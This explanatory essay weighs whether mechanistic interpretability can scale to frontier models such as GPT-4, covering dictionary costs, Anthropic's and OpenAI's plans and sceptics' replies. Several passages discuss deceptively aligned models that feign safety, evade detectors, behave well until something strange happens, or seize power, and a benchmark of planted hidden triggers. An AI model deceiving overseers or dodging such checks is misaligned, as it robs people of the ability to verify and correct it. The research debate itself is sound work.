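Some evidence from later models suggests that total parameter count is a better guide to what a model contains than the number of parameters used per token. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on obscure facts, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Across mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for parameters used per token. Li mainly sought to estimate the sizes of closed models from how many facts they know, but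 those estimates could be off by about threefold in either direction, and individual estimates depend on the scoring method.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) points to the same conclusion. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, in this case truth, from a model's activations. A Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion per token, had a probe error of 0.044. The trend for its model family predicted an error of 0.028 for a model of its total size and 0.089 for one of its per-token size. On a logarithmic scale, the measured error was closer to the prediction for total size. A model from Google's Gemma family showed the same pattern, but two models are a small sample, and reading one property from a model is far easier than explaining the model.

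The router also needs explaining. None of the four smaller systems had one, so size ratios don't account for the work of finding out why a model sends a token to one expert rather than another.

The size gap can even shrink without anyone explaining more of OpenAI's main model. Erdil estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had only around 200 billion parameters, though this could easily be off by a factor of two. If that is right, OpenAI's main model went from 26 times the size of Chinchilla to about three times.

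### Behaviour, difficulty and labour

Four things are worth measuring separately: model size, the share of a model's behaviour that researchers have explained, how difficult that behaviour is, and how much human work the explanation took.

The share of behaviour explained is the hardest to measure. The percentages in the table are shares of different things. The 79% is a share of how much one layer helps with predicting text in general, the 87% is a share of GPT-2 small's preference for one name over another, and the 80% is a share of the direct push towards the right letter in Chinchilla's answers. None is a share of everything the model does, and nobody has a list of a model's behaviours that could serve as the denominator. Bricken and colleagues called the extent of their explanation the question they were "least able to answer". They noted that it could mean the fraction of the loss they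 had made interpretable, the amount of behaviour they could understand, or the fraction of the model's true features they had found, if a definite set of such features exists.

In the table, the share explained tends to fall as the models get larger. Researchers explained most of what one layer contributes in the one-layer transformer, while in Chinchilla they explained one step in answering multiple-choice questions. Interpretability tools worked on a model with 70 billion parameters, but the fullest explanations were still of much smaller systems.

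The explained behaviours were also much easier than the ones that made GPT-4 impressive. The name task has a three-step solution. GPT-4 scored at around the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and got 86.4% on MMLU, the benchmark from which the Chinchilla team took its questions, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, GPT-4 explained why a photograph of a smartphone with a large, outdated monitor plug in its charging port is funny. Nobody can write down a short procedure for that, so researchers would not have had a candidate algorithm to look for, whereas Wu and colleagues had one for price checks in Alpaca.

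However, exam scores are only a rough guide to how hard a behaviour is to explain. Most adults can tell that 1745 is later than 1732, yet Hanna and colleagues could not explain how GPT-2 small's MLP layers make the comparison. GPT-4's scores were also uneven, with the top mark in Advanced Placement biology but a rating below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a programming contest site.

The work of interpreting a model doesn't grow in proportion to its size. Chinchilla has about 36 times as many attention heads as GPT-2 small, but researchers studying Chinchilla had 32 heads and 13 MLP layers to interpret, not many more than the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for names. A computer can run the patching experiments on thousands of heads. Working out what the important ones do is slower, and researchers have to start again for each new behaviour. If that pattern held for GPT-4, the number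 of behaviours would be a bigger obstacle than the number of parameters.

The work of judging a dictionary's features by hand grows with the number of features. Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's activations into 11 intervals from weak to strong, and their one human judge scored 412 intervals in all. Scoring every interval for all 4,096 features in the main dictionary would have taken about 45,000 judgments, 109 times as many. The largest dictionary for the same layer of 512 neurons would have needed 1.4 million. OpenAI had avoided this manual work in GPT-2 XL by having GPT-4 write the descriptions, but most of them were poor.

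### What the dictionary method would have cost

Bricken and colleagues gave two examples of what it might cost to apply their method to larger models. The first concerns the size of the dictionary. The encoder and decoder matrices each have one entry for every pairing of a neuron with a feature. For a layer of 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as wide:

features = 100 × 10,000 = 1 million

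parameters ≈ 2 × 10,000 × 1 million = 20 billion

That is more than 13 times the size of GPT-2 XL, for a single layer. If the dictionary stays 100 times as wide as the layer, doubling the layer's neurons quadruples the dictionary's parameters.

The largest dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* had 131,072 features for 512 neurons. That is about 134 million parameters, slightly more than all of GPT-2 small. The MLP layer it decomposed had about 131,000 weights, so the dictionary was roughly 1,000 times as large as the layer.

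Applying these figures to GPT-4 is only illustrative, because OpenAI has not published its layer widths. Giving each of the 120 reported layers a 20-billion-parameter dictionary would take 2.4 trillion parameters, more than GPT-4 itself reportedly has. The leaked expert sizes imply much wider layers than this assumes. With MLP blocks of the usual shape, a dictionary 100 times as wide as its layer has about 400 times as many parameters as the layer. Separate dictionaries for all 16 experts, which together have 1.78 trillion parameters, would therefore need around 700 trillion. Researchers could reduce that number by using narrower dictionaries or studying only a few layers.

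The amount of data needed to train an autoencoder for GPT-4 was also unknown. Because many features are rare, Bricken and colleagues thought finding them might require running the autoencoder on a substantial fraction of the large model's training text. They had used about 8 billion activation vectors for their one-layer transformer. GPT-4's training set contained about 13 trillion tokens, according to the leak reported by The Decoder. Bricken and colleagues considered it plausible that training the autoencoder could cost more than training the original model, which for GPT-4 would have meant more than the leaked figure of $63 million.

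Bricken and colleagues could not say how likely this was, because nobody knew how the best dictionary width or the amount of data needed would change with model size. OpenAI had used scaling laws to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Bricken and colleagues wanted similar laws for dictionaries but did not yet have them.

The second example concerns the strict test that they did not run, in which a language model predicts every feature's activation at every token from its written explanation. With 100,000 features and one passage of 4,096 tokens:

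100,000 × 4,096 ≈ 410 million predictions

Patel and Wong give GPT-4's price as $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. At one token per prediction, one passage would have cost about $24,600, near the top of Bricken and colleagues' estimate of $12,500 to $25,000. Half that token price gives roughly the bottom of the range. A thousand passages, still a small sample of text, would have cost between $12.5 million and $25 million.

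For a rough comparison with GPT-4, we can again assume that each of its 120 layers had a dictionary of 1 million features. The total would be 120 million features, 1,200 times as many as in the example, and simulating a single passage would have cost between $15 million and $30 million at October 2023 prices.

By December 2024, according to Erdil, OpenAI was charging $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. At that price, the 100,000-feature example would cost about $4,100. But the method would still need a separate prediction for every feature at every token unless someone found an approximation, which Bricken and colleagues thought might exist.

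## The case that the gap could be closed

When Anthropic presented work by its researchers Bricken and colleagues in October 2023, it wrote that, for the first time, it saw the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models as "engineering rather than science". Bricken and colleagues still thought that applying their method to a frontier model might cost more than training the model had. Researchers at OpenAI were hopeful because they expected language models to take over the work of explaining. Nanda, a co-author of the Chinchilla study, thought that large models were messy in much the same way as small ones, so researchers could learn a lot from models that were cheap to study.

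These views rest on different premises, and evidence against one may leave the others intact.

### Anthropic's bet

In March 2023, Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet". It made the bet because even better behavioural tests can't show whether a model is safe or "deceptively aligned", meaning that it only pretends to be safe. Either kind of model could behave well, even on tests that deliberately tempt it to misbehave. Anthropic thought that telling the two apart was nearly impossible with other approaches but "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It hoped that researchers would one day audit a model much as programmers review code, and either find the unsafe parts or give strong guarantees that there are none.

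The evidence that the gap could be closed was modest. Members of Anthropic's team had found circuits in image-recognition networks and then in small language models, including a mechanism that seemed to account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Anthropic said superposition made the problem harder, and pledged to change direction if other work looked more promising.

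Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explained how a method that starts with tiny parts of a network might eventually support claims about the whole of it. The route has four stages:

1. Undo superposition, so that researchers can see the model's features.
2. Work out the circuits that connect the features.
3. Find larger patterns that organise the features and circuits.
4. Use a complete set of features to make claims about everything the model could do.

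Researchers need to identify features first because the number of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of the model. A layer with 100 features, each either present or absent, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to examine. But if each feature means the same thing whatever else is present, 100 descriptions are enough to make sense of any state. Polysemantic neurons can't serve as these units because their meaning depends on what the other neurons are doing. This is why Anthropic regarded uninterpretable neurons as a serious roadblock, and why it put so much emphasis on the readable features in a one-layer transformer.

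Starting from small parts is slow. Olah considered starting instead with a guess about the model and looking for evidence, but such evidence is too easy to find. An image-recognition network might have a dog-head detector in one layer and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before. A researcher who searches the earlier layer for a dog-head signal will find one even if the network hasn't yet combined those features, because together they predict a dog's head very accurately. If a circuit is small enough, a researcher can settle such questions by mathematical reasoning.

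Olah wanted broader descriptions of a model to be grounded in its features and circuits, and did not expect anyone to explain a frontier model one circuit at a time. Similarly, programmers seldom think in machine instructions and mathematicians seldom work from axioms, but both can go back to them to check a doubtful claim.

The final stage is the most ambitious. Olah wanted to be able to make claims like "a model will never lie". Behavioural tests measure how often a model lies on the inputs tested, whereas this claim covers every possible input, including ones unlike anything in the training data. Researchers might be able to support such a claim by examining all of the model's features, since examining every input is impossible.

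Researchers would have to show that deception features play no part in certain circuits, such as those that determine what the model tells its users. They could not just check that the model has no deception features, because a model that knows much about people has to represent deception, for example to follow the plot of a spy novel. The argument therefore needs a good account of the circuits as well as a complete list of features. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said it had a significant chance of not working.

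### Organisation among the features

A large language model has millions of neurons and probably many more features, so even a perfect list of them could be too long for anyone to understand. Olah's answer was that features seem to come in families. In image-recognition networks, many features differ only in a simple variable such as orientation, size or hue, and the circuits that compute them vary in the same regular way. Olah's team had also seen a simple family in language models, made up of neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language.

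The dictionary results gave this idea some support. Bricken and colleagues suggested that features such as "the" in mathematical writing might belong to a family with two variables, the token and the context. A family covering 1,000 tokens in 1,000 contexts would have a million features, but researchers could describe it with 2,000 entries and a rule for combining them. However, Bricken and colleagues also suspected that a dedicated feature predicts better than the token and context effects added together. If so, the rule might not be simple.

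Olah also hoped that related features would be closely connected, so that a map of the connections would divide a network into something like brain regions. Image-recognition networks with separate branches do sort similar neurons into the same branch, and a small experiment found signs of the same grouping in a network without branches, but the pattern broke down in later layers. Olah attributed this to superposition, which should favour packing unrelated features together because they interfere least. Most of this evidence came from vision models, and it was a guess that language models would look similar once researchers had undone the superposition.

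Olah was also looking for small mechanisms that explain something visible at the scale of the whole model. The best example was the induction head, which continues repeated text. When these heads form during training, they cause a visible bump in the model's loss curve. Olah thought they probably also explained a bump in the original research on scaling laws, where models go from one layer to two. He speculated that every circuit might lower the loss by some amount, and that scaling laws might reflect the order in which larger models acquire circuits. Induction heads are only one mechanism, however, and an unusually important one.

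### Do the same features recur?

Anthropic's route would be far less work if different models learned the same features, because some of what researchers learned from a small model would carry over to GPT-4, and then to its successor. In 2020, Olah and colleagues compared the alternative, in which features don't recur, to a biology in which every species had completely different organelles. Biologists might then study only a few important species. Interpretability researchers would likewise have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

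In its October announcement, Anthropic described the features as "largely universal between different models". The main experiment behind this claim compared two transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Bricken and colleagues called this the most minimal version of universality anyone could hope for.

Many of the features found in the one-layer transformer resembled ones already described elsewhere, which was another reason to think that features recur across models. Anthropic had found neurons for base64, hexadecimal strings and words in capitals in earlier models with a different activation function. Another researcher's dictionaries had included a similar feature for German text. Some features also roughly resembled neurons for geographical regions in a model trained on both images and text. That model also had neurons for emotions, but the one-layer transformer had nothing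 clearly like them. These comparisons are encouraging but informal, and researchers are more likely to notice the features that match.

Two features can also fire on the same text without having the same effect. In one extreme case, a feature in each transformer responded to the abbreviation "pone", which appears in citations of the journal PLOS ONE. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation between their effects on the logits was negative. Both features strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, and the negative correlation came from their effects on all the other tokens, which were close to noise. When Bricken and colleagues used a measure that counted only effects on the actual next token, features that fired together generally helped with the same predictions.

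### Obstacles that Anthropic's researchers named

Closing the gap would be an engineering problem if researchers already knew what to build and only had to build it larger. That was partly true of dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues had preliminary results suggesting that the method would work on bigger models, and they noted that frontier AI companies are good at difficult scaling problems. But without scaling laws for dictionaries, they could not say whether the method would be affordable for a model like GPT-4.

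Bricken and colleagues also had no reliable test of a good feature. Engineers training a language model can check the loss to see whether a change has helped. Without an equivalent, the researchers described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent. They had hoped that the best dictionary would be the one that described the activations using the least total information. But dictionaries with hundreds of features active at once could beat sparser ones on this measure, even though explanations with hundreds of parts are much harder to read. The researchers still trusted human judgment more than any metric, although it is harder to scale up.

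Attention heads were another gap, because the team had decomposed only an MLP layer. The reasons to expect superposition in MLP layers also apply to attention, but no one had yet clearly shown that a similar method would work on attention heads.

Bricken and colleagues thought that even if superposition were completely solved, at least one more fundamental barrier to understanding a model would remain, which was getting from microscopic findings to a macroscopic account. They suggested either finding larger structure, as Olah hoped to, or automating the analysis. Anthropic's phrase therefore describes extracting features much better than it describes understanding a model, and even extraction still needed a better way to recognise success.

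One suggestion for managing large models relied on feature splitting. Researchers could use a small dictionary to find the broad categories of a model's behaviour, then a larger one to examine the categories that mattered in detail. This had worked for base64, where the larger dictionary revealed an unexpected distinction. The approach would save effort when researchers had a particular question, but showing that a model never lies would still require searching the fine details of every category.

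### OpenAI's plan to automate the work

When OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, it wrote that inspecting neurons by hand doesn't scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. It argued that its own method, in which a model writes the explanations, "scales with the pace of AI development", because better models should write better explanations.

This was part of a broader strategy. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that nobody knew of a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became. They wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research better and faster than people, rather than look for such a solution themselves. They believed the system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and that people would find judging its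 research much easier than doing it themselves.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that a useful interpretability technique has to be detailed enough to deal with individual neurons, so that it doesn't miss anything, and broad enough to cover the whole model, because all the parts are connected. Most existing techniques did only one of these. Leike proposed working out the detailed method first and then having a model repeat it everywhere, but admitted that this was a simplification. Leike also thought it reasonably likely that AI would at some point improve very quickly, in which case human researchers would have no chance of keeping up unaided.

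For the plan to work, explainers have to improve faster than the models become harder to explain. OpenAI had found that explanation scores rose with better explainers and fell with larger subject models, and it was unclear what would happen as both grew. OpenAI had also raised scores without a stronger explainer, by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples to its explanation and revise it based on how the neuron responded to them, and by training the subject model with a different activation function.

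A stronger explainer is of limited use without a dependable way to tell when its explanations are wrong. The automatic scores were meant to provide one, but Huang and colleagues found that even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates. Their result counts more heavily against the scoring method than against automation in general.

The plan also faced the problem of superposition. Leike told AXRP that single neurons were not quite the right thing to explain, and that finding a better unit could well be much harder than scaling up the explanations. OpenAI depended on the kind of work Anthropic was doing to find that unit. OpenAI also wanted models to find whole circuits and to form and test hypotheses as a researcher would, but in 2023 GPT-4 was only describing the text that made a neuron fire. Leike said the team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research tasks and found it "just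 not very useful", so the argument for automation was mostly about models that did not exist yet.

Olah saw a significant chance that automation would prove very important, but preferred interpretability that people could follow themselves. The objection was partly aesthetic. Olah compared automated interpretability to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no person can fully take in. Olah's more serious worry was that researchers who use one AI system to check that another is safe need a reason to trust the checker, and whatever makes the checker unreliable might also undermine their other safety methods. As a compromise, models could speed up the research while people verified the important parts.

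Leike, Schulman and Wu had listed similar problems. They wrote that an AI assistant's subtle biases could grow when people rely on it for evaluation, and that even the least capable model able to help with alignment might be too dangerous to use. They also acknowledged that OpenAI was underinvesting in interpretability.

OpenAI's researchers could accept some of these doubts because they needed less from interpretability than Olah did. Leike called it "neither necessary, nor sufficient" for alignment and thought there was a good chance of solving alignment without understanding models' internals. Interpretability's main value would be as an independent check. If developers don't train a model to pass an internal inspection, passing is stronger evidence of alignment than doing well on the tasks the model was trained for.

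When the interviewer mentioned induction heads and the indirect object circuit, Leike praised the work but said that interpretability had not yet produced a "slam dunk" on language models. Leike said it would be really cool to use interpretability to discover something new about a GPT-4-sized reward model, the network that scores a language model's answers during training. A flaw in the reward model could cause bad behaviour in every model trained with it. Finding one such flaw would be valuable even if researchers did not understand most of the network, so by this standard they could succeed with GPT-4 while explaining only a tiny part of it.

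### Nanda's case for small models

Nanda drew a more cautious lesson from the Chinchilla study. The standard methods had basically kept working at 70 billion parameters, although Nanda called running them on such a large model a "massive infra pain". What the important heads responded to was messy, but Nanda guessed that this kind of mess occurs in models of every size. If so, researchers can study it in small models, where experiments run much faster. Nanda felt only "mildly more optimistic" about this approach after the study. Nanda was neither a main contributor to the study nor its main adviser.

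In the discussion under Nanda's post, someone asked whether training a model for longer would clear up the mess. One reply was that there is good reason for models to be messy, because using several cues at once works at least as well as choosing one. A head that has to find option A can use its position at the start of the list, its label "A", and anything else that helps. Another reply was that if the second option in the training text always has the label B, the model gains nothing by distinguishing "the second option" from "the option labelled B".

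This explanation would apply to models of any size, which supports Nanda's guess. It also suggests an experiment in which researchers train one small model on lists with ordinary labels and another on lists with random labels, then compare their heads. The experiment is only practical with small models, because using a 70-billion-parameter model would mean paying for its training twice.

Nanda's argument depends on small and large models being alike in the ways that matter. It doesn't require dictionaries to be practical at GPT-4's size, or language models to explain one another well. It leaves open how researchers would work through the large number of behaviours in a frontier model, though Nanda hoped for better tools that find circuits automatically.

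The argument also applies only to behaviours that small models have. Anthropic had argued in March that large models are qualitatively different from small ones, and that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Researchers can learn how heads combine cues by studying a small model, but they can't find the mechanism of a behaviour it doesn't have. The Chinchilla team had already run into this limit, since only the largest model could do the task they chose.

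## The case that the gap would stay open or that closing it would not help

Sceptics made three claims about the gap, often in the same essay. The first was that researchers would not explain frontier models before those models became dangerous. The second was that the published successes were weak evidence of how the methods would do on harder problems, because researchers had picked tasks that suited their methods. The third was that even a complete list of a model's features would not show whether the model was safe. Any of these could be true without the others, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

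### Whether the gap could close in time

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made all three claims in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Nanda had listed 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer, and Segerie disagreed with most of them. The post appeared on 17 August, two months before Bricken and colleagues published their dictionary of features, so Segerie judged Anthropic's plan without that evidence.

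Segerie thought auditing a model for deception was out of reach, and could not see how anyone would audit GPT-4 when much smaller models took so much work to understand. By Segerie's estimate, fully understanding the circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose between "Mary" and "John" would take a three-hour video, yet that circuit explains only a single token and not why the model considers those two names at all. In another study, researchers refined their hypothesis about induction heads in a two-layer model four times and restored 86% of the loss, but they did not expect to reach an explanation that people could fully understand.

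Each circuit also covers just one narrow behaviour, whereas an audit for deception would have to cover far more.

To estimate the remaining distance, Segerie used a scale from Evan Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. It has eight levels:

| Level | What researchers would be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Explain most of the important parts of a trained model |
| 2 | Explain how and why those parts develop during training |
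| 3 | Train a model to satisfy an interpretability tool without making the tool unreliable |
| 4 | Establish whether a property exists anywhere in a model that isn't trying to hide it |
| 5 | Explain why such a property developed |
| 6 | Reliably train such a model to have, or to lack, a property anywhere inside it |
| 7 | Detect deception in a model that is trying to hide it |
| 8 | Train that deception away |

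The first three levels concern parts of a model that researchers choose to study. Level 4 and above require claims about the whole model, which a safety check also requires. Hubinger expected levels 7 and 8 to be extremely difficult because a deceptive model could defeat the tools without knowing how they worked. It could follow a simple rule, such as behaving well until something very strange happens.

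Segerie wrote that the field had reached level 2, had already met negative results at level 4, and would be unable to combat deception before level 7. Hubinger was more hopeful about level 6. At that level, developers could prevent a model from acquiring something that deception depends on, such as the ability to plan far ahead, so they would never have to catch a deceptive model. This works only if deception cannot develop some other way.

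Saying that the field had reached level 2 was generous. Some results were at that level, such as the finding that induction heads form abruptly during training. But by Hubinger's definition, even level 1 requires researchers to explain most of the important parts of most trained models, and in 2023 nobody could do that for GPT-4. Hubinger thought that scale was the only new obstacle at level 1 and that it was tractable, because more researchers could cover a few important models and automation could cover the rest. He found essentially no progress on level 3.

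In a 2022 list, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, raised objections that extra time might not solve. Segerie cites several of them. One is that if developers train a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts, they also train it to have thoughts that the detector can't read. This is the problem at Hubinger's level 3. Another is that a model's reasoning may have no explanation that people could understand. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Segerie did not fully accept Yudkowsky's objections but also wanted a delay, and suggested waiting a couple of decades before reconsidering whether to build such systems.

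In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) responds to the worry that neural networks may be impossible to understand by comparing them to living things. Biologists have not given up on understanding living things, he argues, and networks ought to be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that the explanations will be short enough to use.

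### What the replies on timing establish

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment under Segerie's post that new science should not be judged by whether its practical uses can be described in advance. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and he thought that was enough reason to pursue it.

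Ngo's reply rebuts the demand that every research project explain in detail how it will reduce risk, but it gives little reason to expect breakthroughs in time, because unpredictable ones could just as easily come too late. The same argument would also support almost any basic research on AI. Ngo accepted part of Segerie's complaint about priorities, agreeing that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. At ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, 14 of the 16 research projects in June 2023 were about interpretability.

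Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who commented under the post, tried to define success for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers should be able to take a randomly chosen part of a model and explain it almost completely. For Greenblatt, that meant that an AI rebuilt from the explanations would be as good as the original would have been with 90% of its training compute. Greenblatt also guessed that the explanation of a whole model could be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, counting one bit per parameter:

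1 trillion bits ÷ 1,000 = 1 billion bits

1 billion bits ÷ 10 bits per word = 100 million words

That is about 200,000 pages. The same formula gives about 25 pages for GPT-2 small and 360,000 for GPT-4, if the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is right. These are minimum lengths based on a guess, but they suggest that nobody could read a full explanation of GPT-4, so people would have to search or query it with software.

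Greenblatt thought existing work was very far from this standard. The best explanations of curve detectors in InceptionV1 recovered about half of the loss. Greenblatt estimated that this was well under 10% of what training had achieved, because each further improvement in loss takes much more compute than the last. And researchers had chosen those neurons because they looked understandable.

Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, was more optimistic. In *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, the transcript of a public debate on 23 September 2023, Bushnaq agreed that most published interpretability research was very bad and that none of it was of practical use yet, but expected good interpretability to be feasible and saw no reason why it should take particularly long.

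The argument starts from the fact that language models can handle text they have never seen. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, as many as GPT-3 has parameters, fitted to text from the internet would in effect memorise that text and fail on anything new. GPT-3 does not fail this way, so what it has learned must be much simpler than its parameter count suggests.

Bushnaq also had a mathematical explanation. In a neural network, many settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour. If the settings that fit the data perfectly form a line, the solution is as simple as if the network had one parameter fewer; if they form a plane, two fewer, and so on. Bushnaq believed that training finds solutions with very many of these spare dimensions. On this view, researchers had struggled because they were using the wrong units, and explaining a network neuron by neuron was like studying a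 laptop by asking which transistor belongs to the web browser.

Segerie called this one of the best arguments he had heard that interpretability is feasible, but replied that people might not be able to understand even a short description. Bushnaq had already called the step from a simple description to a readable algorithm a leap of faith. The argument therefore gives a reason to think there is something to find, but doesn't show that researchers can find it soon. Bushnaq later co-wrote a paper on a method for finding it, which splits a network's parameters into parts with short descriptions. That paper is the subject of AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025).

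*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply to Segerie, concedes more about timing, which it treats as the most important objection. Its author, Dmitry, thinks that very strange and powerful AI will probably arrive before researchers have even rough tools for tracking deception inside models. Dmitry answers that the field may be further along than it seems, like physics in the early 20th century, when physicists had many new ways to probe atoms but did not know which results were fundamental.

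The essay aims only to describe futures plausible enough to rule out a blanket dismissal, and Dmitry does not rate any of them as more than 50% likely. That is enough to justify some research on interpretability, but not relying on it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much more confident that the field is on the right track, but he too has written that AI is ahead of efforts to interpret it, and that the field must move fast "if we want interpretability to mature in time to matter".

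Segerie also predicted in the post that if DeepMind announced it had found a deceptive model, its researchers would most likely have used ordinary prompting, and certainly not interpretability alone. In a review of the post around the end of 2024, Segerie noted that the first major evidence of deceptive abilities had indeed come from testing models' behaviour, but by then thought that "out of reach" had been a little too strong.

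### Whether researchers had picked convenient problems

On 9 February 2023, Stephen Casper of MIT began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 12-part series of posts about what interpretability research had and had not achieved. Casper (2023) complained that researchers studied toy tasks, hand-picked their examples and seldom tested whether their explanations were useful.

Toy tasks are a problem even for someone who expects the methods to scale. If a person can write a short program for a task, researchers know roughly what mechanism to look for before they examine the model. For harder behaviours nobody has a candidate mechanism, and Casper regarded coming up with one as the hard part. Success on a toy task shows little about whether researchers could do that. Casper thought automating the search for hypotheses was the only kind of mechanistic interpretability the AI safety community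 should prioritise.

The complaint about testing was broader. Suppose a researcher finds an image that strongly activates some neuron, and the image looks like a dog. That suggests a hypothesis, but researchers often presented such hypotheses as findings. Casper looked up every paper at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, with "interpretability" in its title. There were four, and none tested its method in a way that an engineer would find convincing. Casper wanted researchers to show that an explanation let them do at least one of the following:

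- predict how the model will handle new and interesting inputs
- change the model's behaviour by editing it
- replace the model with a simpler program that does the same job

Casper and several colleagues built a benchmark by planting 12 hidden triggers in an image-recognition network. People then tried to identify the triggers in a multiple-choice test, using the output of nine interpretability tools. Even with the better tools, they were right less than half the time on average. The task resembles a real safety problem because a hidden trigger might not appear in any test data.

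Casper also set two challenges, each a small trained network whose labelling rule he kept secret. Nobody had chosen them for being easy to explain. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both at a weekend hackathon. They report in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that they found the rule and the mechanism for the first network, which classified images.

The second network was a one-layer transformer. In their follow-up post, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how it produced its labels but did not recover the original rule. They argued that nobody could realistically find the rule by studying the network, because the network had not learned it. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper accepts this as a solution. The result is useful for safety, since developers need to know what a model has learned, which may differ from what they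 tried to teach it. It also weakens the charge that the methods work only on problems chosen to suit them. But both networks were tiny, so the solutions don't answer Casper's point about scale.

The Chinchilla study partly addresses the question of scale, but it left out how the model determines the correct answer, for which nobody had a hypothesis.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, replying to Segerie, partly agreed with this criticism of the field. Shah had become less excited about explaining simple algorithmic tasks by hand, because such projects kept using the same well-tested techniques, and preferred to try interpretability on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, even where other methods might work better. A researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at the practical task and so discover the mistake.

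Potts also advises the field to study problems that matter, but rejects the claim that it has produced nothing useful. Potts points out that work on induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model, and that studying how transformers represent word positions helped make today's very long prompts possible. These are good examples of analysis improving AI systems, but a weaker defence of mechanistic interpretability, because Potts includes informal analysis that did not try to reverse-engineer a model.

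The lack of benchmarks was the easiest of Casper's complaints to fix. *MIB* (2025) compares interpretability methods on four tasks. Two were already familiar, including the name task, and the other two were chosen, according to the paper, because researchers had not studied them. But the Chinchilla team had examined one of those, answering multiple-choice questions, two years earlier. Casper also stayed involved in the field, co-authoring *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Bushnaq and others.

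### Whether a complete list of features would show that a model is safe

Suppose researchers overcame all these difficulties and could list every feature in GPT-4. Nanda uses the name "enumerative safety" for the idea of searching such a list for dangerous abilities or intentions. Segerie considered this "doomed from the start", for several reasons:

1. A feature is neither safe nor dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to guns shows that the model can recognise guns, not that it would help anyone to use one.
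2. Researchers could not make the list anyway. Nobody had a firm definition of a feature, and because of superposition they would have to check every combination of neurons.
3. Dangerous abilities are made of ordinary parts. A model's awareness of its own situation probably includes knowing the date, the place and what its user needs, and removing that knowledge would make the model less useful.
4. A model could deceive people even if none of its parts were dangerous, through the way the parts interact with one another and with the outside world. For example, it might look up a plan in a book and follow it, in which case the plan would not be inside the model.

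Segerie also quoted Hubinger's argument that there may be nothing to find yet. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may contain no plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model might still seize power if the chance came.

The October 2023 dictionary weakened the second reason, since Bricken and colleagues found readable features without checking every combination of neurons. When the transcript of the debate with Bushnaq came out, Segerie added a note that the paper had changed his mind a little. However, Bricken's team still could not tell when its list of features was complete.

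Olah's plan already had an answer to the first reason, which was to study circuits as well as features. Segerie dismissed this as enumerative safety again, with circuits in place of features. That seems too quick, because the connections between features contain information that a list of features lacks. A gun feature that feeds into refusals is different from one that feeds into instructions for building guns. But circuits would help less with a plan that the model looks up or has not yet made. Hubinger had also warned that researchers could miss deception in the interactions between parts they understood individually.

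Most of the people who replied to Segerie did not defend enumerative safety and proposed other uses for interpretability. Abram Demski, who was considering working in the field, agreed that the version Segerie described was a bad idea but said it was not what he had in mind. Bushnaq thought that if lying suited a model's goals, the model would use its general understanding of people to do it, and did not expect to find a "lying component". Bushnaq wanted to use interpretability to find out what a goal is inside a network, so that theories about how to give AI safe goals could be tested against real systems.

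Shah suggested using interpretability to strengthen other safety methods. In debate, one such method, two AI systems criticise each other's answers so that a human judge can spot mistakes. With interpretability tools, they could also criticise each other's internal reasoning, though Shah was unsure how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. These replies are compatible with Segerie's objection to lists. They don't explain how well the proposed uses would work, and in 2023 nobody had shown that the uses worked well.

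*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* offers a way to check for deception without a full list. An engineer can tell whether a bridge will stand without tracking every crystal in the steel, because those details affect the bridge only through a few large-scale properties such as strain. If language models have a similar structure, only a few high-level behaviours may be active at any token. Deception would be one such behaviour, and software could check for it at every token with little computation.

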